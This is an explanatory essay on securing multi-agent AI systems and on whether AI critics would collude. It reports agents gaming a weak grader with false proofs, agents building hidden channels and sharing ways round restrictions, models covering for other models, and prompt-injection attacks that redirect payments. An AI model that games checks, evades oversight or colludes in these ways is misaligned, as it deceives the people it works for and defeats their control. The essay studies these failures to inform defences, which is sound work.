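Yudkowsky has another objection, which applies even if the critics never collude. AI systems that catch each other lying have to think about other minds, and about deception in particular. He would rather have one system that thinks only about nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). It would start with no knowledge of minds or AI design, and an alarm would sound if it began to reason about them. Developers would then have to abandon the whole line of research. If they only stopped that train of thought and let the system continue, he says, a later one would escape detection. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks it safer than having AI systems check each other for lies.

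Drexler did not answer this point in the discussion. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could know that anyone can design such powerful technology without thinking about minds. The objection also faces a practical difficulty, because today's language models learn about deception from human writing, which is full of lies and schemes, before anyone makes them critics. It still counts against training that makes a model much better at deception or at detecting it, but many critics don't need such training. For example, a critic can notice that a factory plan ignores a flood risk without considering why the proposer left it out.

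### Too weak to matter or too strong to trust

Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked how they would use those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler called this "the key question" and answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak can still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attack and defence, as long as each task has limits on time and resources. He thought people could use them to build strong physical defences before more dangerous systems arrive. The defenders would move first and could gather far more resources than a later attacker. A commenter agreed that such systems would be powerful enough, but guessed that finding them would take at least 100 times the resources going into general, integrated ones, so less careful developers would build the general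 ones first.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, had already raised this concern in July 2022 as a dilemma for Drexler's broader proposal to divide advanced AI into many separate services. Soares expects the division either to lose what makes intelligence powerful, so that the services don't matter, or to leave one service with so much general intelligence that it contains the whole alignment problem. He also expects undivided systems to improve rapidly and end the world before people with separate services can prevent it.

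Drexler replied that this confuses the services proposal with his argument about collusion, which does not require anyone to limit intelligence. His reply answers the charge of weakness, but it is less convincing against the charge that one component then contains the whole alignment problem. To answer that, Drexler has to argue that a strong component nobody trusts is tolerable if it cannot act alone and other components will expose it, which again depends on whether the components collude. The reply also does not address Soares's point about speed.

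### Two players or many

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, takes a position between Drexler and Yudkowsky. Drexler convinced him that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but he thinks this requires careful design and a large ensemble of systems. For two players without constraints, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become superintelligent. His example is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other.

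The game partly supports both halves of this view. With two agents and the same payoffs, an agent should stay silent if it thinks its partner is more than 40% likely to do the same. With 20 independent agents, it needs to be more than 95% confident that each of the other 19 will stay silent. But 20 prompts to one model are not the ensemble Dalrymple has in mind.

Dalrymple answered Soares's dilemma on behalf of his own design, the "open agency architecture". He accepts that one component would contain a great deal of general intelligence. People would direct it by writing formal specifications, which are mathematically exact statements of the conditions a result must meet, and software would check its results against them. He also accepts that this sidesteps the deeper problem of building a system to which humanity could defer forever. He calls the design a compromise, justified by the shortage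 of time and theoretical progress.

His design also uses AI in places where collusion could achieve little. Some search algorithms run faster with good hints but give correct answers even when the hints are bad. One such algorithm, branch and bound, can find the cheapest delivery route by dividing the possible routes into groups. It discards a group once it has proved that every route in it costs more than the best one found so far. An AI system can suggest which group to examine next or how to prove a higher minimum cost for a group, while ordinary software checks each proof. If all the AI systems conspired to give bad suggestions, the search would take longer, but it would not return a wrong answer. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's incentives, but it works only for problems whose solutions software can check.

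## The case for limits enforced outside the agents

Dalrymple's route-finding example is safe whatever goals the AI systems have, because ordinary software checks every proof they submit. Security engineers want similar protection for agents that browse the web and spend money. They assume any agent might follow a stranger's instructions or work against its operators, and they look for rules that hold in both cases.

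Later messages can lead an agent to break a rule in its prompt. Suppose a company tells its payment agent never to transfer more than £5,000 without a manager's approval. The model receives this rule as text, in the same stream as emails, web pages and messages from other agents. It will usually follow the rule, but a later message may lead it to treat a transfer as already approved, or to treat the supplier as exempt from the limit. If the payment software itself refuses transfers above £5,000, the limit holds whatever messages the agent receives.

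Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of attacks and defences. They argue that several failures that look different share one cause, a loss of separation at some boundary. These failures include tool misuse, memory poisoning and prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The survey lists five boundaries: those between an agent and its users, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents and the outside environment. A message from another agent should count as a contribution that the recipient may use or ignore, and problems arise when the recipient treats it as a trusted command.

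### One payment and four mechanisms

Suppose a research agent looks up a new supplier on the web and sends a summary to a payment agent, which can transfer money. Someone has hidden an instruction in the supplier's web page to send money to a different account. The research agent cannot pay anyone, but its summary might lead the payment agent to send the money. The payment agent would then be what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority because someone without that authority tricked it.

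With isolation, the operator gives each agent a separate environment, such as a virtual machine, containing only the files and passwords it needs. The operator opens only the necessary network connections and deletes the environment when the job ends. If the web page leads the research agent to run a harmful program, the program will not find the payment password, which is on another machine. But the two agents have to exchange information to be useful to each other, and the summary travels over a connection that the operator opened on purpose. Isolation also depends on the software that enforces it. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they found channels that nobody had meant to give them.

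Access control checks each request an agent makes to use a tool or read data. The operator sets rules for which agents may use which tools, on which data and within what limits, and software refuses any request the rules don't allow. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes Progent, a system whose rules cover the details of a request as well as the name of the tool. Progent can narrow an agent's permissions automatically, but widening them requires approval. In the example, access control stops the research agent from making a payment itself and the payment agent from sending £9,000. But it allows a transfer of £4,900 to the wrong account, because the payment agent is entitled to make payments of that size.

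Information-flow control also takes account of where the request came from. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "confidential", and anything an agent derives from the data inherits the label. The web page is labelled untrusted, so the summary and the payment request based on it are untrusted too. The payment tool rejects untrusted requests, however convincing the summary is. Labels can also protect secrets, for example by keeping the company's bank balance from an agent that can post on the web. Xi gives the example of Fides, which labels messages, actions and tool results and checks the labels before any consequential action.

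Nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's output came from which input, so a cautious system labels everything the research agent writes after it reads the page, including the supplier's real account number. To pay the supplier, the company needs a way to change the label, such as having a clerk phone the supplier and confirm the account. If the clerk confirms the wrong account, the payment still goes through.

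The remaining mechanism checks each message between agents before delivering it. The software can require a fixed format, so that the research agent can send only a name, an account number and an amount, not a paragraph of persuasion. It can also look for text that resembles known attacks, which stops a crude command to ignore previous instructions. Neither check stops a correctly formatted message with the wrong account number. Only information-flow control would stop that message, but it would also block one with the right account number.

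### Blocking a request because of its origin

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework that combines access control with information-flow control. It uses mandatory access control, in which the operator sets the rules and the agents cannot change them. SEAgent is meant to prevent agents from taking any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. People usually can't list that minimum in advance, so SEAgent uses labels to approximate it.

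Each tool gets labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its results are trusted, and whether they are private. Databases get labels for trust and privacy, and agents for trust alone. In the experiments, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for every transfer of information, and it searches this graph for forbidden paths before a tool runs. One rule denies any path from untrusted external data, through any number of agents, to a tool that performs a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity. The payment example matches this rule because the path runs from the web page through both agents to the payment tool.

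Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two sets of attacks, InjecAgent (80 tools) and AgentDojo (74 tools). On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. An earlier design called IsolateGPT, which puts each tool in its own compartment, let through 0.8%. But when attackers planted text in a database that IsolateGPT's coordinating model reads, between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded, because the compartments protect the tools but not the coordinator. SEAgent stopped all of these attacks too.

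The zeros are unsurprising because SEAgent blocks every forbidden path, whether or not there is an attack. An attack that needs such a path cannot succeed if the labels are right. It is harder to know how much legitimate work follows the same paths. On API-Bank, a collection of everyday tasks with 52 tools, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which combined a Wikipedia search with recording health data or booking an appointment. A company that pays invoices it receives by email would probably trigger the rule many times a day. SEAgent can ask the user instead of refusing, but if the user permanently allows a pattern, a later attack along that path would also succeed.

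The checks took only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, but SEAgent's handling of memory had larger drawbacks. SEAgent clears the agents' contexts after each request, because a harmful instruction left there could influence them later with no arrow to show its origin. A memory component then restores the relevant items along with their arrows. With this component, SEAgent got 68% of API-Bank tasks right, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent, and used about a third more tokens. On tasks that needed two tools, SEAgent got 50% right and the unprotected agent got 74%. In longer multi-agent tasks, the component cut token use by 32% to 39% by leaving out irrelevant history.

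There is much less evidence for groups of agents. Ji and colleagues demonstrated one multi-agent attack, in which a search agent from an untrusted source got a smart-lock agent to open a door. They also showed how SEAgent would block it. When they measured performance in systems of five and nine agents, they did not apply the security rules, because language models were simulating the tools.

They also assume that agents exceed their permissions only when prompted by hostile input from outside. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so if two trusted agents decided on their own to steal from the company, the four rules in the experiments would not stop the payment, because no untrusted source would appear on the path. An operator worried about collusion would have to reverse the default and allow only listed paths, which would also block more legitimate work.

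### Screening the text of messages

In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested checks on the messages themselves. Their system has a planner, several workers and an agent that writes the final answer. ChannelGuard checks text whenever it moves between these agents or enters from the user, a tool or stored memory.

Each check splits the text into sentences and uses a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares these numbers with those for 20 known attack phrases and scores each pair for similarity, with 1 as the closest possible match. The highest score is the text's risk score. ChannelGuard blocks text that scores 0.60 or more, cuts text that scores between 0.42 and 0.60 down to its first two sentences, and passes the rest. The same text always gets the same decision, whichever model the agents run on.

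The attacks were designed to make a harmless marker appear in the final answer. Hossain and colleagues tested 30 questions for each combination of attack and model, and did more than 5,700 runs in all. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded on the three models that were tested against all of them.

| Attack | Protection | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's request | None | 33% | 80% | 77% |
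| | ChannelGuard | 17% | 3% | 10% |
| Instruction in a tool's output | None | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| | ChannelGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded instruction | None | 67% | 63% | 57% |
| | ChannelGuard | 67% | 60% | 57% |

ChannelGuard worked well against direct instructions on the two small open models, but the improvement on GPT-5 was too small to rule out chance. ChannelGuard also blocked all 30 attacks through tool outputs on each of five models, though those attacks hardly ever succeeded without it. Hossain and colleagues still see a benefit, because an application that relies on its model or cloud provider for safety may lose that protection when it changes either one. In their GPT-5 system without ChannelGuard, Microsoft's cloud filter accounted for 54 of 90 safe outcomes in one group of attacks.

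Rewording defeated the checks almost completely. The phrase list gave ChannelGuard some help in the tests because one phrase contained the marker the attacks were trying to produce. That phrase was the closest match in nearly half of the blocks on the open models. But when Hossain and colleagues replaced the marker with random text, ChannelGuard still blocked at least 28 of 30 tool attacks on those models, so its blocks did not depend on the marker alone.

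A language model that classified the user's input did much better on reworded attacks. None of these attacks succeeded against the two open models, but 43% succeeded against GPT-5. A model can recognise a reworded request that a fixed list of phrases would often miss. But an attacker can try to persuade a model that reads hostile text, and engineers wanted to avoid that risk by enforcing rules outside the agents.

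Each check took about 5 milliseconds, and accuracy on 30 maths problems did not change. The system's main overhead was a separate Claude model that scored each worker's output five times for safety. It used 31% of all tokens in the GPT-5 runs and about 62% in the Qwen runs.

### Checking who authorised an action

A payment agent may receive a message that a manager has approved a transfer. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes who can deliver such a message, who can give the approval, and who can make the payment. It uses a separate graph for each, because an agent that relays an approval may have no right to give one.

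In Zhu and colleagues' design, the payment tool checks a digital proof of authorisation before it acts. The signatures must apply to this particular claim and payment, they must be recent, and the signers must include a group the policy accepts. They call the size of the smallest acceptable group the "authority cut". It is one if a single manager can approve a payment, and two if the policy requires any two of three managers. An attacker who controls fewer signers than the authority cut cannot produce a valid proof for a false claim, provided nobody can forge or share signatures and the honest signers do not sign false claims.

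Zhu and colleagues gave four models invalid proofs in 48 tasks. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54%, while GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The tool carried out none of these requests, but as Zhu and colleagues point out, this follows from the design, since the tool rejects every invalid proof. The 52% and 54% rates are more informative because they measure how often those two models would have taken the action if their own judgement had been the only protection.

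A valid proof does not make a claim true. In a separate test with 80 tasks, Zhu and colleagues varied how many signers an attacker controlled. Actions based on false claims went through 0% of the time when the attacker controlled too few signers to satisfy the policy, and 100% of the time when it controlled enough. The tool can verify the signatures, but it cannot independently check whether the expense was genuine. Only Llama passed the checks for inclusion in this test, and those checks partly selected for the expected behaviour. The results therefore confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but do not predict how other models would behave.

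Requiring more signatures helps only if the signers fail independently. As with critics, copies of one model may all accept the same forged invoice.

Signatures can also make agents too trusting. In an earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a signed delegation of authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim. They became more likely to act on true claims by a similar amount, so the signature didn't help them tell true claims from false ones. Stricter rules may make agents too cautious. Under a two-of-three policy, Claude requested the action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true, so a company using such an agent would fail to make almost all of its legitimate payments.

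All of these tasks were synthetic. Zhu and colleagues also tried to test the whole chain from message to payment, but excluded that test because intermediate agents had not followed the required message format.

### Private data and the communication graph

The same mechanisms are supposed to keep private data from reaching the wrong agent. Yang and colleagues note that messages between agents can leak data even when the final answer reveals nothing. Messages can also leak data in combination, even if a rule that checks each one separately would approve them all. For example, one agent may be allowed to say when a patient has an appointment, and another to say which specialist works on each day. An agent that receives both messages can work out what kind of illness the patient has.

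The communication graph also affects data leakage. A hub that screens requests can keep a compromised agent from asking every other agent for data, but if the hub itself is compromised, it can ask them all. Designers should not rely on keeping the graph secret, because Yang and colleagues cite work in which attackers inferred it.

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, measured how much information one malicious agent can extract in a system with no hub. Each agent does the part of a task it can handle and passes the rest to another agent of its choice. The agents also remember earlier tasks and consult similar ones when new work arrives. The malicious agent could not read the other agents' memories directly or see messages between them, but it still obtained up to 94% of the relevant earlier tasks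 from those memories. Limiting direct access was not enough, because the other agents gave the information away in the course of normal work. The 94% is the worst case reported, and it does not show how much leakage a different communication graph would have prevented.

Zhu and colleagues did compare different graphs, though they measured actions based on false claims instead of leaks. When the final message stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect, defined as at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excludes zero. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, the route mattered, but its effect depended on the model. Under one approval policy, switching from one route to another cut actions based on false claims by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and raised them by 7 for Llama. A designer therefore cannot judge a graph without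 knowing whether and how its agents rewrite the messages they pass on.

### Gaps in the tests

Most of this evidence comes from systems with a fixed set of agents. Yang and colleagues found 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them, no agent could join during a run, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. But swarms may start new agents as they work, and companies may connect their agents to those of other companies. SEAgent's labels do not change while the system runs, so it would need an extra rule for deciding how far to trust a new agent.

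Researchers have also seldom tested whether a defence blocks every route to the same harm. If the company blocks the summary, the research agent might still write the false account number into a shared supplier file, where the payment agent might read it. Jing and colleagues add that a series of steps can be harmful even when each step looks harmless. A rule against payments above £5,000 won't stop ten payments of £900 unless the software also keeps a running total.

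Recovery has received less attention than prevention. Even after the company stopped the research agent, the false account number would remain in the supplier file and in other agents' notes. To recover, the company would have to find every copy, undo what agents had done because of it and withdraw any permissions they had passed on. Jing and colleagues expect this to be much harder when agents share memory than with a single agent.

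These tests also often don't show whether communication caused the failures. Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluations of attacks that could also be run against a single agent, but only six compared the results with those for a single agent. The enforcement software needs testing too, since a central checker that can see and block everything would be very useful to an attacker who controlled it. Yang and colleagues found little evidence on attacks that overload or disable such controls.

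### Content that obeys every rule

The main limit of this approach is that rules constrain what agents do but cannot ensure that content that follows them is accurate or honest. More testing would not remove this limit. Ji and colleagues give an example from a test of another defence, CaMeL, which fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to read a message containing her daughter's ID and then give her daughter access to the front door. An attacker had put a different ID in the message. The agent carried out the planned steps and gave access to the attacker.

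The same applies to critics. Software can block a code change until a critic has signed it, and it can make the signature impossible to forge. But it cannot detect whether the critic examined the code carefully, missed a fault that its model always misses, or agreed with the proposer to let the fault through, because each case produces a valid approval from an authorized critic. Enforcement can therefore make a critic's objections binding, but it cannot ensure that the critic raises them.

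Laws and colleagues dealt with this limit by adding judgement back. Their system keeps a signed record of every action, which the agents cannot later deny or alter. An auditor then checks the record, using ordinary software to look for violations of the protocol and a language model to look for harmful behaviour that complies with it, such as a wrong answer in the correct format. The auditor detected 98% of attacks and attributed them to the right agent, including attacks that broke no rule. However, it detected them after the event, which is too late to stop an irreversible payment. Laws and colleagues also assumed that malicious agents do not collude and that all other agents are honest. An auditor that runs on the same model as the agents could share their blind spots, and signing the record does not prevent that.

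## The case for open, audited channels and rules the agents enforce

Software can check who signed a message and whether its format is correct, but someone still has to judge whether the content is true. In a swarm, the agents may be well placed to do this because they read each other's work as it appears. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore propose giving agents open channels that people monitor, and ways to dispute each other's work and help enforce the rules.

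One argument for open channels is that agents without a legitimate channel may create their own. In June 2026, OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki during a task where they were supposed to only read the internet. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that they pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also set up their own message board, and METR (2026), the research nonprofit that investigated, found that its data was missing a small fraction of the relevant communication and activity.

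The DeepMind researchers conclude that removing legitimate channels only encourages agents to build hidden ones. They would instead offer channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored", as quoted in The Indian Express. They expect agents to use a good open channel rather than build their own, and they expect honest agents and human auditors to notice misconduct in it. Their experiment gives evidence on whether agents notice misconduct, but it cannot show whether open channels prevent hidden ones because all of its agents had open channels from the start.

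### A hundred agents at a mathematics conference

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). They wanted to see how a swarm collaborates, not to test whether it would cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They ran 100 agents, all on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them they were peers at a scientific conference. The news site tbreak reports that the agents had the same core instructions but randomly assigned mathematical specialisms.

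The agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements written in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check. Some were easy exercises, and others were unsolved problems, such as whether any Fermat number (a number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1) is divisible by a square larger than 1. An automated grader accepted or rejected each proof. The first accepted proof permanently locked the problem, so no other agent could get credit for it.

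The agents could post on a public bulletin board, send each other private messages, report bugs and grievances to the organisers, and read a shared library to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. Their instructions said that proofs had to be genuine, and that the grader would detect any attempt to bypass its checks and give the submission zero credit. In fact, the grader made only lightweight checks and did not fully verify that a proof established the intended statement (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*).

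The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found a weakness in the grader. The grader accepted prover-theta's false proofs, and the system published them in the library, where other agents studied them and copied the method. Some also shared the method in private messages. Over the next 27 minutes, agents claimed the remaining 34 problems.

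After the discovery, the swarm solved one problem every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds before, even though the remaining problems included those it had so far failed to solve. Someone watching the count of solved problems might have become suspicious, but nobody was watching for this.

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the 100 agents into four groups. Clark gives each group's percentage, which is also its number of agents.

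| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the instruction and used the exploit |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on genuine proofs and never noticed the exploit |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 opposed it, so the cheats were outnumbered but still won. The split also matters for the dispute over copies, because all 100 agents ran on the same model but chose differently once they had different specialisms and had seen different messages and proofs. An operator therefore cannot assume that copies will all join a scheme or all refuse.

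### Why honest agents began to cheat

The converts first saw evidence that nobody was enforcing the rule. The agent prover-mu initially feared losing credit, but then saw other agents' false proofs enter the library without consequence and concluded that the warning was a bluff. The organisers could not carry out their threat, and anyone who looked at the accepted proofs in the public library could see this.

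Honest work also became less likely to succeed. Suppose the 34 problems disappeared at a steady rate over the 27 minutes. An agent that started a genuine proof immediately and needed 20 minutes would have had a 7 in 27 chance, about 26%, of finding its problem still open when it finished. One that needed half an hour would have had no chance. Prover-nu tried to compete using only mathematics and gave up after cheats took problems it was working on. Prover-zeta wrote of an ethical dilemma, but cheated faster as the number of open problems fell.

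The threatened penalty would have been weak even with a better grader. An agent caught cheating would get zero credit for that submission, the same as an honest agent that lost the race. An agent with little chance of proving a problem therefore had little to lose by cheating.

To deter such an agent, the organisers would have had to take away more than the credit it tried to steal. Let *d* be the probability of catching a cheating agent and *F* the number of extra credits it loses if caught. If successful cheating earns one credit and honest work earns nothing, an agent gains credits on average by cheating when 1 − *d* is greater than *dF*. The extra penalty therefore has to exceed one credit if the chance of detection is 50%, and four credits if it is 20%. No penalty is large enough when *d* is zero, and the converts had good reason to think it was.

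### Why the whistleblowers could not stop it

The whistleblowers understood the problem well. Prover-beta examined the library after losing a difficult problem, warned three other agents privately, filed bug reports and announced that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored the system's integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the weakness with its own test, without submitting a false proof. It then posted a warning on the public board, reported the weakness and left the simulation.

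None of this removed any false proofs from the library. Kumari notes that the agents could not remove fraudulent submissions, block other agents, reopen problems or impose penalties. The organisers could have done these things, but nobody read the complaints until after the run. The whistleblowers' strongest protest was to stop work, which left more of the problems to the cheats.

Warnings did not reach most of the swarm either. The public board was open to everyone, but 62 agents spent the 27 minutes on mathematics and never learned of the exploit. An open channel exposes misconduct only to the agents that read the channel, and an agent working on a hard proof has little reason to stop and read complaints.

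Several agents, including some converts that had themselves cheated, suggested better checks, such as comparing each finished proof with the original problem in a separate environment. Paglieri and colleagues don't think better checks are enough, because exploiters will keep finding new weaknesses and can act faster than the people fixing them. This seems too pessimistic for mathematics, since software can verify a formal proof against a fixed statement very reliably. Their argument is more convincing for work such as research reports or software design, where no such checker exists.

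### Rules for a shared resource

Paglieri and colleagues take their remedies from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation water. Each fisher gains by catching more, but if everyone does so, the stock collapses. Ostrom found that some communities avoid this by making and enforcing their own rules, instead of relying on private ownership or an outside authority. According to Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, she established that such institutions have to suit local conditions.

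In the DeepMind experiment, the library was a shared resource, and false proofs made it less useful to anyone looking for real techniques. The list of open problems was also shared, and every problem that a cheat claimed left fewer for the others.

The paper proposes dispute procedures, graduated sanctions and collective rule-making. Under one possible dispute procedure, prover-beta could have acted on its complaint by challenging a proof in the library. The system would then have hidden the proof and reopened the problem until someone had checked the proof. This would have slowed the copying and let honest agents work on those problems again.

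Under graduated sanctions, penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. Prover-theta might have lost its credit for the first false proof, some of its earlier credit for the second and its right to submit after the third. A mild first penalty limits the harm from a mistaken accusation, and the later ones deter agents that have nothing to lose on any single problem. Collective rule-making would have let the agents adopt a new rule during the run, such as requiring two agents to check a proof before it enters the library.

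These measures would have addressed the converts' reasons for cheating. Prover-mu would have seen penalties instead of accepted fakes, and prover-nu would have got another chance at its problems. But the procedures would have had to work within minutes. If people had taken an hour to decide each dispute, the cheats would have claimed every problem before the first ruling, though the rulings could still have reversed the results.

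Dishonest agents can also abuse the power to challenge proofs. Because each accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, a competitor could gain by disputing a valid one and reopening the problem. A penalty for failed challenges would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest agents that were only fairly sure a proof was wrong. A careful check can settle a dispute about a mathematical proof, but when the dispute is about whether a software design is safe, the judge may know no more than the two sides.

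### How far the case supports the remedies

The Next Web and tbreak both report that the pattern recurred in independent runs, but the result still comes from one model and one kind of task, with a grader that was easy to fool. Prover-phi suspected that the organisers had planted the open problems to test its conduct. If other agents suspected this too, more of them may have blown the whistle than would in ordinary work.

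Paglieri and colleagues proposed these remedies after seeing what went wrong, but did not test them. They think the institutions were badly designed, not that the agents can't follow norms. That explanation fits the 24 whistleblowers better than the nine exploiters, which ignored a clear instruction. A fair test would repeat the experiment with tools for disputes and sanctions, and compare how many problems the cheats claimed in each run.

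The open channels also helped the cheating spread. Prover-theta found the weakness alone, so cutting off communication would not have stopped it from cheating. But the other agents mostly learned the method from the library, and without it each would have had to find the weakness independently. The library did let whistleblowers see the fraud, but only once it was already spreading there. Designers could keep much of this benefit by showing proofs to auditors immediately and to other agents after a delay.

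Openness does not ensure that a group's norms are good. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one agent in the Hugging Face incident wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning. It tried to delay, but other agents apparently persuaded it to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. The group cooperated, and even showed self-sacrifice, in order to cheat. If most agents in a swarm are inclined to cheat, letting them make the rules will help them do it.

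Paglieri and colleagues point out that there was little internal dissent in the incidents with hidden channels. Agents did dissent in their own experiment, which used open channels, but the models, tasks and instructions were different too, so the channels may not be the reason. Open channels also didn't stop the agents in Anthropic's pricing game from matching each other's prices through listings that everyone could read.

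Sanctions also require some of the conditions that Drexler wants to remove. To punish repeat offenders, a system needs lasting identities, records of past conduct and repeated dealings between the same agents. Colluding agents could use those records to find reliable partners and retaliate against whistleblowers. A designer who makes agents forget each other therefore weakens peer enforcement as well as collusion.

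It is also less clear whom to punish than in a fishing village, because an operator can copy or restart an agent. The agent prover-theta had saved its discovery in memory for later runs, so suspending that one instance would have left the method available to any successor that read the notes.

Agents may also be reluctant to punish each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven models, which suggest that an AI manager may not assess another agent accurately if a poor review could get that agent shut down. Mild first penalties might make agents more willing to report each other, though no one in the DeepMind experiment could impose penalties. Anthropic also finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.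 Making and enforcing common rules requires this harder kind of cooperation.

Someone also has to read the open channels. Clark suggests that people could use them to watch for deception and perhaps intervene. But after the Hugging Face incident, METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze them. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected any. A structured channel would be easier to audit than those transcripts, but a large swarm would probably still need AI auditors.

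### Simulating the cost of rules

Aiersilan and Savitt built a simulation in which they could change governance rules one at a time and measure the drawbacks. Most of the simulation uses simple scripted programs instead of language models. Some programs are honest, and others are opportunistic, deceptive or openly hostile. They interact in pairs over 20 rounds of 15 steps, and the simulation software imposes the rules.

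The framework gives each interaction a "soft label", *p*, the estimated probability that it was beneficial, instead of calling it safe or unsafe. A formula calculates *p* from a weighted score of four signals. Progress on the task has a weight of 0.4, and the other three have weights of 0.2 each: how much work had to be redone, how often checkers rejected the work or flagged misuse of tools, and how engaged the partner was.

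The probability *p* is useful because it shows expected harm that a simple "safe" label would hide. In the standard setting, a beneficial interaction earns the pair 2 points, while a harmful one loses them 1 point and does 2 points of harm to others. When *p* = 0.6, the pair can expect to gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, and others can expect to lose 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Aiersilan and Savitt call the average of 1 − *p* over accepted interactions "toxicity", and they compare it with welfare, the total the agents earn.

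They varied five rules and ran each setting five times. In the table, each row moves from a looser setting to a stricter one.

| Rule | Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge agents for expected harm to others | 0 to 100% of the harm | 0.315 to 0.315 | 262 to −68 |
| Tax each interaction | 0 to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| Audit interactions at random | 0 to 50% of them | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
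| Reduce reputations each round | 0 to 30% | 0.292 to 0.303 | 118 to 108 |
| Freeze agents above a toxicity limit | Limit of 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147 to 109 |
| | Limit of 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 to 0.335 | 109 to 38 |

Only freezing clearly helped, and only at the middle setting. Lowering the limit to 0.35 cut toxicity by about 8% but also cut welfare by about 26%. Lowering it further made both worse.

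The largest fall in welfare occurs partly because welfare did not include harm to others until agents were charged for it. At a toxicity of 0.315, an average interaction earns the pair about 1.06 points and does 0.63 points of harm to others. When each agent is charged for the full 0.63, the pair loses 1.26 points, which is more than it earned. The agents were scripted and could not respond to the charge by behaving better, so toxicity stayed the same.

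Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict governance cut welfare by 40% without improving safety. Welfare was 181 in a group without rules and 109 in a strictly governed one, and toxicity was 0.300 in both. But the 40% does not measure the effect of the rules alone, because the strict group also had different payoffs and seven agents instead of five, including an openly hostile one.

Another weakness of fixed limits was that programs written to stay just within them produced a high toxicity of 0.353, along with the highest welfare of any scenario, 355. Prover-theta similarly satisfied the grader's checks without doing the mathematics. A continuous measure such as *p* can show quality declining before an agent crosses a limit, provided the measure is accurate. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they did not calibrate theirs against human judgements.

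Sanctions based on this scoring might even punish whistleblowers, the agents the system most needs. In a companion experiment, agents with explicit safety instructions scored slightly worse on toxicity because their cautious language received lower marks for cooperation. Prover-beta, which accused its colleagues of fraud and stopped work, would probably score badly on both engagement and task progress.

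The rules seem to work better when agents can adapt. In another companion simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the charge for harm with a changing standard for accepting interactions. Toxicity fell by 34% and welfare recovered strongly. Their tests with language models were small and used older models, such as Claude 3.5. None of the experiments let agents decide on sanctions themselves.

Older work on game-playing agents gives more direct evidence that peers can enforce agreements. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* describes agents that made contracts in a game of negotiation and betrayal. Some responded to a broken contract by trying to lower the offender's chances for the rest of the game. The researchers then trained other agents to exploit these punishers over many games, and those agents still kept more than 99.7% of their contracts. They broke a few late in the game,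 when the immediate gain was high and the other players could do little to retaliate. Agents in a swarm racing for its last few problems have the same opportunity, so a penalty would have to last beyond the end of the task.

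## Will AI critics really oppose AI proposers?

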